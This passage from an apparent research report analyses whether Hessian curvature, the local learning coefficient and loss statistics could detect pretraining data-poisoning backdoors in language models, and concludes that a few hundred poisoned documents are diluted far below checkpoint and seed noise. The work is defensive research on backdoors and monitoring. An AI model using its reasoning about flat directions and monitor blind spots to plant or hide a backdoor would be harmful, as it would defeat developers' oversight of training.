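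The largest eigenvalues have a similar limit. Weyl's inequality implies that adding pH_trigger can move any eigenvalue by at most p times the largest curvature in H_trigger. Suppose the largest curvature on poisoned documents is 100 times the largest on clean ones. The top eigenvalue then rises by at most 0.016%, regardless of whether the two directions align.

These limits apply when two datasets are compared at the same weights. A poisoned run also ends with different weights from a clean run, which could change H_clean itself. The formula does not limit that change, and only experiments on backdoored networks can measure it.

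### Why a weak component may produce no eigenvalue of its own

A small addition could still be noticeable if it created an eigenvalue separate from the rest. In many large matrices, most eigenvalues form a continuous band called the bulk, and any eigenvalue beyond its edge is easy to spot. Random-matrix theory gives the strength an added component needs to produce such an eigenvalue.

The best-known result is from Baik, Ben Arous and Péché's *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. A sample covariance matrix records how N measured quantities vary together across M samples. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all but a few directions. With limited data, the estimated variances spread over a range, called the bulk, even where the true ones are equal. If M/N = γ², the upper edge of the bulk is (1 + 1/γ)². Baik and colleagues proved that the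 largest estimated variance rises above this edge only if some true variance exceeds 1 + 1/γ.

With as many samples as quantities, the bulk ends at 4 and the critical value is 2. If one direction has a true variance of 1.9, nearly twice that of its neighbors, the largest eigenvalue is still 4. If the true variance is 3, the largest eigenvalue rises to 4.5. The proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data, and the paper conjectures the same critical value for real data.

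A Hessian is not a covariance matrix. For sums of matrices, the relevant theorem is in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009), which also covers real matrices. Take a large matrix X with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and add a component of strength θ along a single direction u. A number z outside the bulk is an eigenvalue of the sum exactly when

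Σ |u_k|² / (z − λ_k) = 1/θ

where u_k is the part of u that lies along the k-th eigenvector of X. If u points in a random direction, it has a roughly equal share in every eigenvector, and the left side becomes the average of 1/(z − λ) over the whole bulk. This average grows as z comes down toward the edge. For many common spectra it reaches a finite maximum there. If 1/θ is above that maximum, the equation has no solution outside the bulk, and the added component produces no separate eigenvalue.

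For a symmetric matrix with independent random entries, the bulk is a semicircle and the critical strength is half the edge. A component 10% above that strength moves the top eigenvalue only about 0.5% past the edge. Below the critical strength, the top eigenvector has no overlap with u in the limit of a large matrix, so it wouldn't reveal the added direction either.

In the mixture, the added component's strength is p times the curvature on poisoned documents. In the semicircle case, that curvature must exceed 1/(2p) times the edge of the clean bulk, or about 310,000 times the edge in the 13-billion-parameter run. If the backdoor instead uses a direction in which clean documents have no curvature, the new eigenvalue is p times the curvature on poisoned documents. For it to pass the edge, the curvature must exceed 1/p times the edge, or about 620,000 times in the same run.

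| Poison fraction | Curvature needed in a random direction (semicircle bulk) | Curvature needed in a flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 × edge | 50 × edge |
| 0.1% | 500 × edge | 1,000 × edge |
| 0.0035% (250 documents, 600M model) | 14,000 × edge | 29,000 × edge |
| 0.00016% (250 documents, 13B model) | 310,000 × edge | 620,000 × edge |

These figures are idealized because the theorem assumes that the direction u is random and independent of X, that the bulk has a definite edge and that the matrix is very large. A real H_trigger comes from the same weights as H_clean, and because each poisoned document begins with ordinary text, the two must share much of their curvature. Trained networks also tend to have some large eigenvalues well outside the bulk. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi note that their result still holds when X has such outliers, but a new eigenvalue could then leave the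 bulk and still be smaller than dozens of existing ones, so someone would have to recognize it as new.

The figures are therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude, but the gap between the rows is large enough that this matters little. A curvature 25 or 50 times the edge is conceivable, so an experiment with 2% poison might well show a new eigenvalue. That result would be weak evidence about a run with a few poisoned documents per million.

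### Backdoors and flat directions

The larger figure, for a flat direction, may be the more relevant one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue that a backdoor has to use flat directions to stay hidden. They take the Hessian of the loss on trusted, clean examples and sort its eigenvectors by eigenvalue. Those with eigenvalues above a cutoff span the sharp subspace, and the rest span the flat subspace. A mechanism that worked through sharp directions would change clean predictions, and standard tests would probably catch it. So a mechanism that leaves clean performance intact must work mostly through directions that barely change the clean loss.

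In a quadratic approximation near a minimum, moving the weights a distance a along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the clean loss by about ½λa². If the clean loss may rise by at most δ, the weights can move at most about √(2δ/λ) in that direction. They can therefore move 100 times as far in a direction with 1/10,000 of the curvature.

The approximation holds only for small moves from a minimum. A larger change to the weights could raise the clean loss in one part of the network and compensate for it in another, and a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is not at a minimum. "Must" is therefore too strong, although the tendency seems plausible. To the extent that it holds, monitoring the top of the spectrum would likely miss the backdoor, because its curvature, already multiplied by p, would be among the many eigenvalues close to zero.

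Keenan and colleagues turn the argument into a proposition about pairs of examples. Suppose someone perturbs the trained weights at random many times and records the loss on each example every time. Two examples that depend on the same weights should have losses that rise and fall together. If the perturbations are approximately Gaussian, the covariance of the two losses is about

Σ g_i g′_i / (βλ_i + γ)

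Here g_i and g′_i are the slopes of the two losses along the i-th eigenvector, λ_i is the clean curvature in that direction, and β and γ control the size of the perturbations. According to the proposition, the covariance is zero if one gradient lies entirely in the sharp subspace and the other entirely in the flat subspace. This is because in every direction one of the two slopes is zero.

The sum gives flat directions the most weight, whereas the top of a Hessian spectrum contains no information about them. The team uses the covariance to score individual inputs, so it is a targeted statistic.

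They checked the geometry on a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute its whole Hessian. It classified handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They trained it for 60 epochs (passes through the data) on clean images, then for 100 more with 2% of the images poisoned. The trigger was a faint pattern of random noise that made the network answer "0". Across five seeds, clean accuracy averaged 93.5% and attack success 97.6%.

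The 208 sharpest eigenvectors contained 90% of the gradient energy (the squared length of the gradient) for clean images, while reaching 90% for triggered images took 1,605. Poisoning also changed the weights mostly in flat directions.

The separation is far from complete. The 1,605 eigenvectors are the sharpest 13% of all directions, so the backdoor's gradient avoided only the very sharpest ones. Keenan and colleagues accept that exact separation is too strong an assumption, and they derive a weaker condition for telling triggered inputs from clean ones. Detection works if the product of two quantities is above 1. The first is the square of how much more the trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with triggered ones, and the second is how much more of the triggered gradient lies in the heavily weighted flat directions. In the test, the product was 1.15.

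The square root of this product is the ratio of the two correlations, so a value of 1.15 means clean images correlate with the trusted set only about 7% more strongly than triggered images do. The calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way along every eigenvector. In the experiment, triggered gradients pointed the same way as the trusted ones less often than clean gradients did, so the actual gap was probably wider.

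This test has other limitations. Its poison fraction was more than 10,000 times that of the 13-billion-parameter run. The backdoor was also introduced after clean training had finished, when the network had little else to learn. The second stage switched off weight decay, which steadily pulls weights toward zero. This change would probably have let the weights drift along flat directions even without poison. A control run with 100 more clean epochs under the same settings would show how much of the movement came from the backdoor. The Gaussian approximation is another weakness because it requires a Hessian with no exactly flat directions, and real networks have many. The authors therefore offer the analysis as geometric intuition.

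Averaging can also hide a backdoor's effect on clean data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a very small model, in which a single neuron with a quadratic term learns to separate two classes of points after an attacker has added a trigger to a fraction π of one class and flipped those points' labels. The poison shifts the neuron's decisions on clean points by an amount proportional to π. But the shifts in the two classes are opposite and cancel in the overall accuracy, which changes only in proportion to π². For a π of about a millionth, that is around one part in a trillion. Accuracy on each class separately would change in proportion to π, which is a million times larger.

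### What the learning coefficient measures

Eigenvalues describe the curvature in one direction at a time, and a direction with zero curvature may still slope upward farther out. The LLC takes account of such directions by measuring volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a solution w* at a local minimum of the loss and draw a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings inside the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks toward zero, the volume follows the law

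V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number. In the simplest case, m is 1 and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

In a round bowl with two weights, where the loss is w₁² + w₂², halving ε halves the area where the loss is below ε, so the LLC, λ, is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴ instead, it is zero along both axes, and halving ε shrinks the area by only about 16%, so the LLC is ¼. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has an LLC of d/2, and networks with many flat directions have much lower values. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC the same but can alter Hessian eigenvalues a great deal.

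In theory, the learning coefficient λ is not diluted. Suppose the loss is w₁² + pw₂², where p is the fraction of text that contains the trigger and w₂ matters only for that text. The settings with a loss below ε form an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε/√p. Changing p changes the area but not the exponent of ε, so λ = 1 for every p above zero. If p is exactly zero, w₂ has no effect and λ = ½. The ideal LLC therefore rises by ½ whether w₂ matters for one document in a trillion or for all of them.

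However, the exponent applies only at very small ε, because the ellipse must fit inside the ball and it extends √(ε/p) in the w₂ direction. For a ball of radius 1 and the p of the 13-billion-parameter run, ε must be below 0.0000016. At any larger ε, the low-loss region is a strip across the ball, and a measurement would give about ½, the same as without the backdoor.

### Estimating it

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with billions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move randomly around the solution:

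λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

L_n is the average loss over n samples, and log is the natural logarithm. E is an average over weights drawn from a distribution that favors low loss and stays close to w*. If the loss is flat in many directions around w*, the drawn weights have only slightly higher loss than w*, so the estimated learning coefficient is low.

The team draws these weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. The sampler starts at w* and takes many small steps, each combining the gradient on a random batch of data, a pull back toward w* and random noise. The team then averages the losses recorded at each step and subtracts the loss at w*.

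Using batches makes the method practical but removes the mathematical guarantee that the samples are unbiased. Furman and Lau (2024) therefore tested it in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. In deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps, the estimates matched theoretical values for models with up to 100 million parameters. In small nonlinear networks, they agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses all the data at every step. These tests started from weights known to be a true minimum. A pretraining checkpoint may not be at a minimum, and if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can even be negative.

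Nobody can calculate from theory how much a backdoor should add to the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) notes that exact values are known only for special cases, and derives upper limits for networks with a single hidden layer. In some cases with two or more inputs, the limit is above the true value.

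### How the poisoned documents enter the estimate

Take each document as one sample, with its loss added up over all its tokens. The average loss rise in the formula then splits into clean and poisoned parts in the usual proportions. The factor in front is n/log n, and the poisoned share is k/n, so the poisoned documents contribute

(k / log n) × (their mean loss rise)

The dataset size almost cancels out. With 250 poisoned documents, the multiplier is 15.8 for the 600-million-parameter model and 13.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger model's dataset has 22 times as many documents. But the poison's contribution to the mean loss shrinks 22-fold.

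This advantage is smaller than it looks. In the larger model, the clean documents contribute about 8.2 million times their own mean loss rise. To recognize the poisoned part, a monitor would need to know the clean part to within about a millionth, as with the loss. There is also a ceiling. If the loss is quadratic along some direction with curvature h, that direction adds

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate, where γ is the strength of the pull toward w*. However sharp the direction, it adds no more than ½. A backdoor with 100 directions of its own could add at most 50, and whether anyone would notice depends on how much the LLC varies between clean checkpoints.

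The calculation also assumes that the estimate uses the whole training set, which is rarely practical. A random sample of 100,000 documents contains 0.16 poisoned ones on average, so poisoned documents usually contribute nothing directly to the estimate. If one is sampled, it contributes about 0.09 times the rise in its own loss.

Researchers may also set the sampler's product nβ directly instead of deriving it from the full dataset. Keenan and colleagues, who use the same kind of sampler for their covariances, set it to 10 for language models. With that setting, the poisoned documents would contribute only about 0.000016 times their mean loss rise to an LLC estimate, even if the sample represented them perfectly, so their effect would again be fully diluted. Computing the LLC on triggered documents alone would avoid this dilution but would require knowing which documents to use.

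A learned backdoor could still change the estimate indirectly by altering how sensitive the model is on clean text. The formulas don't bound this effect, but the flat-direction argument suggests it is small for a well-hidden backdoor.

### Free energy and the near-constant document count

The theory behind the LLC also suggests why the number of poisoned documents needed might barely grow with the dataset. In Bayesian statistics, the free energy of a region of weight space is the negative logarithm of how well the region as a whole accounts for the data. The lower it is, the more probability the region receives. Lau and colleagues give its leading terms around a solution w*:

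F ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n

The first term is the total loss over all the data, and the second is a penalty for complexity. Compare two solutions with the same loss on clean documents, one with the backdoor and one without. Let the backdoor lower the loss on each of k poisoned documents by Δ, and let it raise the LLC by λ_add. The solution with the backdoor has the lower free energy when

kΔ > λ_add × log n

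For a fixed Δ and λ_add, the required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. If k = 250 were just enough for the 7.1 million documents of the 600-million-parameter run, 155 million documents would require about 300, and 8.9 billion about 360. The three values of k that Souly and colleagues tested are too far apart to distinguish a 20% increase from none.

No known published work makes this argument about poisoned documents, so it is a heuristic. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using the same expansion to compare two regions of weight space. According to the paper, when the training losses are about equal, the regions' free energies differ by approximately the difference in LLC times log n. The paper is about grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples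 and much later suddenly learns the general rule.

Even as a heuristic, the inequality can fit almost any result, because nobody has measured Δ or λ_add. If the backdoor saved 100 nats per document, its failure at 100 documents and success at 250 in the largest model would imply a λ_add between about 530 and 1,300. Other values of Δ would give other ranges.

The standard theorem behind the expansion also doesn't cover this case. It describes what happens as n grows while the source of the data, and therefore the poison fraction, stays the same. Here the number of poisoned documents is fixed, so the fraction falls as n grows. The expansion leaves out smaller terms, which might not be small compared with kΔ in a model with billions of weights. The clean losses must also match very closely. If the backdoor gains 100 nats on each of 250 poisoned documents, a difference of 0.00016 nats per clean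 document would outweigh the entire gain.

Seddik and Seddik study small poison fractions using feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representation to the data, rather than free energy. In their model, if the representation is fixed, attack success depends on πα², where π is the poison fraction and α is the strength of the trigger. If the network learns a feature for the trigger, attack success depends on πα⁴ instead. When the poison fraction is cut to a hundredth, keeping the same attack success then requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, compared with 10 times for a fixed representation. Experiments on synthetic data and three image collections showed the same advantage for feature learning.

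This helps explain why backdoors need so little poisoned data, but not why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant, because success in the model still depends on the poisoned fraction. The model would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong for the largest training set of Souly and colleagues as for the smallest, but they used the same trigger throughout. The free-energy heuristic fits the near-constant number better, though it has less support.

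### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

Free energy determines which solutions would be most probable if we could weigh all of them against the data. But training follows a single path through weight space, and it may take a long time to reach those solutions or never reach them. Cullen and colleagues therefore separate the question of which region is most probable in Bayesian theory from the question of when training moves there. In grokking, the network changes while the dataset stays the same, so a formula in terms of the dataset size n can't predict when the change happens.

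Noisy gradient descent with a constant step size can often approximate Bayesian sampling. Pretraining usually doesn't meet those conditions, because developers lower the step size over time and train on most documents only once.

Several results of the poisoning experiments don't fit a purely Bayesian account. For independent samples, free energy doesn't depend on the order of the documents, and the learning rate doesn't appear in the inequality. Yet both made a large difference to the fine-tuning attacks. Further clean training raises log n only slightly, so on this account a backdoor should fade little, but the Pythia backdoors did fade.

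## What these statistics register in ordinary training runs, and how much they fluctuate

Theory doesn't settle how much a newly learned ability will change the loss or the LLC in a real network. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups followed models through training and saw these statistics change as an ability appeared. These abilities, such as handling grammar, help with a large part of all text, so they are easier to detect with whole-model statistics than abilities that help with only a small part.

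### Induction heads and grammar

An induction head is a component of a transformer that copies patterns from earlier in the same text. If an article has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that these heads form in a short window early in training, at about 2.5 billion tokens, and that the training loss shows a visible bump at the same time. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found in *PolyPythias* that the Pythia models start to do better than chance on multiple-choice questions at a similar point, after about 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens.

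An induction head helps only where a token has occurred before and the token after it also repeats. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines two quantities whose product is the share of such places. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier one, and reliability is the share of those repeats after which the next token also repeats. In the paper's ten-token example, frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5, so copying gives the right answer at two of the ten positions. The example is invented, but names, technical terms and stock phrases recur in almost any long document, so the share in real text is unlikely to be tiny.

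Grammar affects even more of the text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, learns grammar. They trained it on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds, and each time the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

At the start of the drop, some of the model's attention heads abruptly began to follow grammatical links, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. The loss kept falling after this change leveled off. Accuracy then began to climb quickly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. When the team added a penalty for following grammatical links, the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities, so the first change seems necessary for the second.

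The two changes appear as one steep drop in the loss curve. Chen and colleagues needed separate measures for attention and grammar to tell them apart. Models trained with the penalty also had an earlier drop of their own, at about 6,000 steps, which they attribute to a competing strategy. A sudden fall in the loss is therefore good evidence that a model has learned something useful, but it does little to show what that is.

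Nearly every word in a sentence depends grammatically on another word, so this ability could improve predictions across almost all the training text.

### Stages in the LLC curve

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* whether the LLC could reveal such changes without anyone knowing in advance what to look for. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated the LLC at many checkpoints. They smoothed the resulting curve and used its plateaus, where the LLC briefly stopped rising or falling, to divide training into stages. They then tested what the model had learned in each stage.

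| Training steps | What the model learned | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and how to use word position | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | First part of the induction mechanism | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Second part of the induction mechanism | −0.40 | +8.62 |
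| 17,000–50,000 | Nothing the team could identify | −0.34 | +1.77 |

The first four stages appeared with all five random seeds. The boundaries between them are hard to see in the model's loss curve, so the LLC added information here. But every ability in the table is general. The first applies to every token, and induction applies wherever text repeats.

The team also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on linear regression. Each prompt contained input-output pairs that followed a new linear rule, and the model had to predict further outputs. It learned two abilities, both of which affect every prompt. It first learned to answer zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. Then it learned to work out the rule from the examples, and the LLC rose by 149.

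The next two stages look more like the formation of a hidden behavior. Over 280,000 steps, the loss (squared error, since this model does not predict words) improved by only 0.12, while the LLC fell sharply, by about 56. During this period the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs, which were rare in its training data, even as its average performance improved slightly.

This is encouraging for the LLC, but a backdoor probably wouldn't have the same effect. As the model lost its ability to handle large inputs, many of the weights that scale its internal signals shrank to zero, and it ended up making every prediction from a few dimensions of its internal representation. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC. The change in behavior on rare inputs therefore came with a change in how the network processed all inputs, whereas a well-hidden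 backdoor would barely change how it processes ordinary ones.

For the regression model, the team also measured the curvature of the loss by estimating the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian throughout training. These showed only one of the four stage boundaries. According to the paper, the sharpest directions dominate these statistics and obscure the finer changes that affect the LLC.

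Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt), to stand out in the LLC curve. They suggest that measuring the LLC for parts of a network, or on other data, gives more detail. Their models are very small by current standards. Furman and Lau tested larger networks, but they checked only whether the estimates were accurate, not whether the LLC reveals a new ability in a language model.

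### How much LLC estimates vary

LLC estimates depend on random sampling, so repeated estimates on the same checkpoint differ. For the regression model, the standard deviation across sampler seeds was 4.2, averaged over training. Individual sampling chains varied much more, so the team averaged ten of them.

This spread is small next to a rise of 149, but larger than the regression model's final change of 3.56 and the language model's fall of 1.57 during the first part of induction. The comparison with the language model is only rough because the two models differ. The team reduced the noise between checkpoints by giving the sampler the same sequence of random numbers every time. The best evidence that the small fall was real is that the stage reappeared with all five training seeds.

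A poisoned document's direct contribution would be far smaller than this noise. With the sampler settings for the two-layer language model and the poison fraction of the 13-billion-parameter run, even a rise of 10 nats per token in the loss on poisoned text would add 0.00035 to the LLC, about 1/12,000 of the regression model's standard deviation. The sampler draws only 400,000 texts per estimate, so about half of the estimates would contain no poisoned document.

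The LLC estimate also depends on the sampler settings. In theory, a backdoor can raise the ideal LLC by the same amount however rare its trigger is, but a practical estimate has to keep the weights close to the checkpoint, which limits how much low-curvature directions can add. With the settings for the two-layer model, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to add ¼ to the estimate, half the most it could add. In the 13-billion-parameter run, a direction that affects the loss only on the poisoned documents would need a curvature of about 2.9 million on those documents to add as much. A weaker pull toward the checkpoint would lower this requirement, but the team found that too weak a pull can make the estimate negative. The estimate also doesn't settle if the sampler's steps are too small, and it can explode if they are too large. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier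 in the run.

A behavior learned late in training would also be harder to detect, because LLC estimates were noisiest then. The team drew no conclusions from apparent subdivisions of the language model's last stage, which covers the final two-thirds of the run. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents began to appear between about 45% and 75% of the way through training. On the same schedule, they would have formed in that stage, where the LLC curve was least reliable.

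### A test on a toy network

A 2026 forum post by a single author reports a less favorable result from a toy network that had to compress several features into two dimensions. This is a standard setup for studying superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the textbook account, the network settles on a poor solution for a while, then abruptly starts using both dimensions fully. The author measured this change with the effective rank of the weight matrix, which jumps from about 1.81 to 2.

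Only about 25% of 20 seeds followed this pattern. When a clean jump did occur, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the LLC also drifted in a setting where the network kept only two features and had no such transition, and the drift there was about three times as large as in the standard setting. The timing was also misleading, because the features emerged at around step 700, while the LLC effect accompanied the later jump in rank.

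Researchers who favor the LLC could raise several objections. The two settings have different data and therefore different loss landscapes, so the drift in one is a poor baseline for the other. Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus in the curve, which a large overall drift doesn't rule out. The seeds with a jump support the LLC, and those without one aren't evidence against it because they had no transition to detect. As a measure of complexity, the LLC should also respond to changes unrelated to the feature a researcher is tracking.

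These are reasonable defenses of the LLC as a research tool, but the last is a problem for monitoring. If the LLC can change substantially for many harmless reasons, a developer who sees it change still has to find out why. The post is informal and its network is tiny, so it can't establish a false-alarm rate for language models, but it does show that a test of the LLC needs control runs in which the transition never happens.

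### Differences between seeds

The PolyPythias project shows more clearly how language models vary. Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the data was divided into batches.

Average performance was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied more. The team compared answers from different runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at roughly 0.5 after about 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Two clean models can therefore have similar scores and still answer many questions differently, so a difference between two models' outputs is weak evidence that one contains a backdoor.

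The paper defines stability as the standard deviation of a measure across seeds. It mentions validation loss as an example but doesn't report its standard deviation, which anyone could calculate from the public training logs. As a rough guide to the scale, the final training losses of the four *SilentCall* runs that differed only in their seed varied by up to 0.007, almost 900 times the 0.000008 nats estimated earlier for the backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter run.

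Even without poisoned data, two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) and reduced accuracy. To see whether the weights could be used to predict these problems, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics at each checkpoint, including the average size of the weights and the spread of their singular values (which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its input in different directions). They then used a statistical model to assign each checkpoint to one of five states based on these statistics.

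Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two unstable runs entered one state too early and later fell back to previous ones, and they left the usual path long before their accuracy got worse. Whole-model statistics can therefore give early warning of some problems, at least those that disrupt the entire network. But the team could predict a run's final accuracy reliably only after about 120,000 steps. They also standardized each statistic across the ten seeds, which a developer with a single large run could not do.

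Clean models also change state several times during stable runs. The models with 160 million parameters did so at about 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000 steps, with little variation between seeds. The last two changes came about 43% and 70% of the way through training, roughly when the 250-document backdoors began to appear in Souly and colleagues' runs. Those runs used other models and schedules, so the overlap is only suggestive. Still, a monitor that flagged every change of state would raise several false alarms in a clean run.

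The training schedule causes some of the variation too. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the model's representation of linguistic information rotated between checkpoints. The rotation roughly followed the learning rate, peaking with it around step 2,000 and then declining. A monitor would have to allow for such scheduled changes before attributing a shift to new behavior.

### Differences between neighboring checkpoints

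A developer who follows only one run can ignore differences between seeds, but the weights also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, an open family of language models. They measured how much benchmark scores varied across the last 30 checkpoints of each run, spaced 1,000 steps apart.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.3% of the average score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. It was 1.4% on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and 3.7% on the math problems in GSM8K. In a model with about a billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by up to 1.7 percentage points. The one-point difference between the poisoned Pythia model and the clean original could therefore easily come from the choice of checkpoint.

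The team also trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs. A developer can therefore use one run to judge which benchmarks are noisy, although the two kinds of noise may differ in size. For most benchmarks, the team needed about 20 checkpoints to estimate the noise's standard deviation to within 20%.

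Loss is much steadier than accuracy. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the loss on the correct answer and compared how clearly each measure separated models trained on 25 different datasets. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the largest difference between models by the variation between checkpoints, so its signal is the effect of training data quality rather than the effect of a backdoor. On Minerva MATH, a collection of math problems, switching to loss raised this ratio from 1.9 to 88.6.

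Even that isn't steady enough to reveal the backdoor. If the 25 datasets had produced models whose losses differed by only 1%, a ratio of 88.6 would mean that the loss fluctuated by about 0.011% between checkpoints. That is about 28 times the backdoor's effect on the mean loss, which is about 0.0004% of a typical loss of 2 nats. The models probably differed by more than 1%, which would make the fluctuation larger. The loss on math answers may vary more than the loss on a broad sample of text, but it would have to vary about 80 times as much for the backdoor to stand out by three standard deviations on the broad sample.

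Testing on more questions helps, but most of the benefit came from the first thousand or so. A benchmark with more than 30,000 machine-written questions fluctuated more between checkpoints than a sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy. The two benchmarks differ in more than size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it is consistent with the earlier argument that averaging over more documents cannot remove a shift that affects many of them together.

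Averaging several checkpoints reduces some of the noise, and Heineman and colleagues found that it usually improved their predictions. But averaging is impractical for detecting a backdoor. If the mean loss fluctuated independently by 0.001 nats at each checkpoint, reducing the noise to a third of the backdoor's effect would take about 140,000 checkpoints. The whole 13-billion-parameter run had about 155,000 batches, and the model would be learning other things throughout.

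### How much of the data a visible transition affects

The loss changes in Hoogland and colleagues' language model allow a rough estimate of the smallest share of text that an ability must affect to be visible, which none of these experiments measured directly. The loss fell by 0.18 nats as the first part of the induction mechanism formed. If the change lowered the loss by 5 nats on every token it affected, which is a lot, it must have improved predictions on about 3.6% of tokens. The loss fell by 0.40 nats as the second part formed, which corresponds to 8% of tokens on the same assumption. A smaller improvement per token would mean a larger share, but some of the fall must have come from other learning, so induction alone could account for less.

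On this evidence, the transitions researchers have seen in these curves affected at least a few percent of tokens, and often nearly all of them. The poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter run was 0.00016%, more than 20,000 times smaller than 3.6%. The experiments include no known ability that affects a share of tokens between those two figures, so we can't tell from them how small a share can be and still produce a visible change in the curves.

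The variation between seeds gives another rough indication of how common an ability must be to show up in the mean loss. The gap between the four *SilentCall* runs was 0.007 nats. An ability that saved 5 nats per affected token would have to affect about 0.14% of tokens to change the mean loss by that much. Comparing checkpoints within a single run might reveal a rarer ability, if the developer could predict the ordinary improvement between them accurately enough.

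## Curvature measured in deliberately backdoored networks

The abilities that were visible in ordinary training curves affected at least a few percent of tokens. Two papers on image classifiers report very large changes in the Hessian when a similar or larger share of the training data carried a backdoor. These papers are the strongest evidence considered here that a whole-model statistic can register a backdoor, although the networks are small and the results date from 2023 and 2024.

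### Sharper minima at a 10% poison rate

In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They poisoned 10% of the data by adding a trigger to images and labeling them with a class of the attacker's choice. A network trained without poisoned data had a top Hessian eigenvalue of 20.1 and classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. All four backdoors in the paper's table had an attack success rate of 100%.

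| Attack | Top eigenvalue | Trace | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 | 6,626 | 93.0% |
| Blend | 715.5 | 7,598 | 94.1% |
| TrojanNet | 616.3 | 8,046 | 89.6% |
| Dynamic | 564.2 | 7,109 | 92.5% |

The top eigenvalues are 28 to 36 times those of the clean network. The team conjectures that a backdoored network ends in a sharper minimum because it has to fit two data distributions, clean images and triggered ones.

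They also removed the backdoors and measured the curvature again. Fine-tuning the whole network on a small clean dataset brought attack success below 5% and the top eigenvalue below 5. Ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer alone left attack success above 93% and the top eigenvalue above 440. High curvature therefore persisted only where the backdoor did. But the fully fine-tuned networks ended up much flatter than the clean network, so fine-tuning must do more to the curvature than undo the backdoor's effect. Fine-tuning the clean network in the same way would show how large that additional effect is.

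The backdoored networks were also 1.1 to 5.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the clean network, so a developer with a clean network for comparison might have noticed a problem without computing any curvature.

A follow-up paper, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024), repeats the figures for these four attacks, so it isn't an independent replication. It adds four attacks, which widen the range of top eigenvalues to 514–718. The highest and lowest of the eight values both come from attacks that leave the labels unchanged, for which the team raised the poison rate to 80% (probably 80% of one class, or 8% of all images). The type of attack evidently affects the curvature too, so comparing different attacks can't show how curvature depends on the amount of poison.

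The team found similar patterns in other architectures and on 12 classes from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The ImageNet plots compare backdoored networks before and after fine-tuning, so they have the same problem as the earlier removal test.

### Which images the Hessian covered

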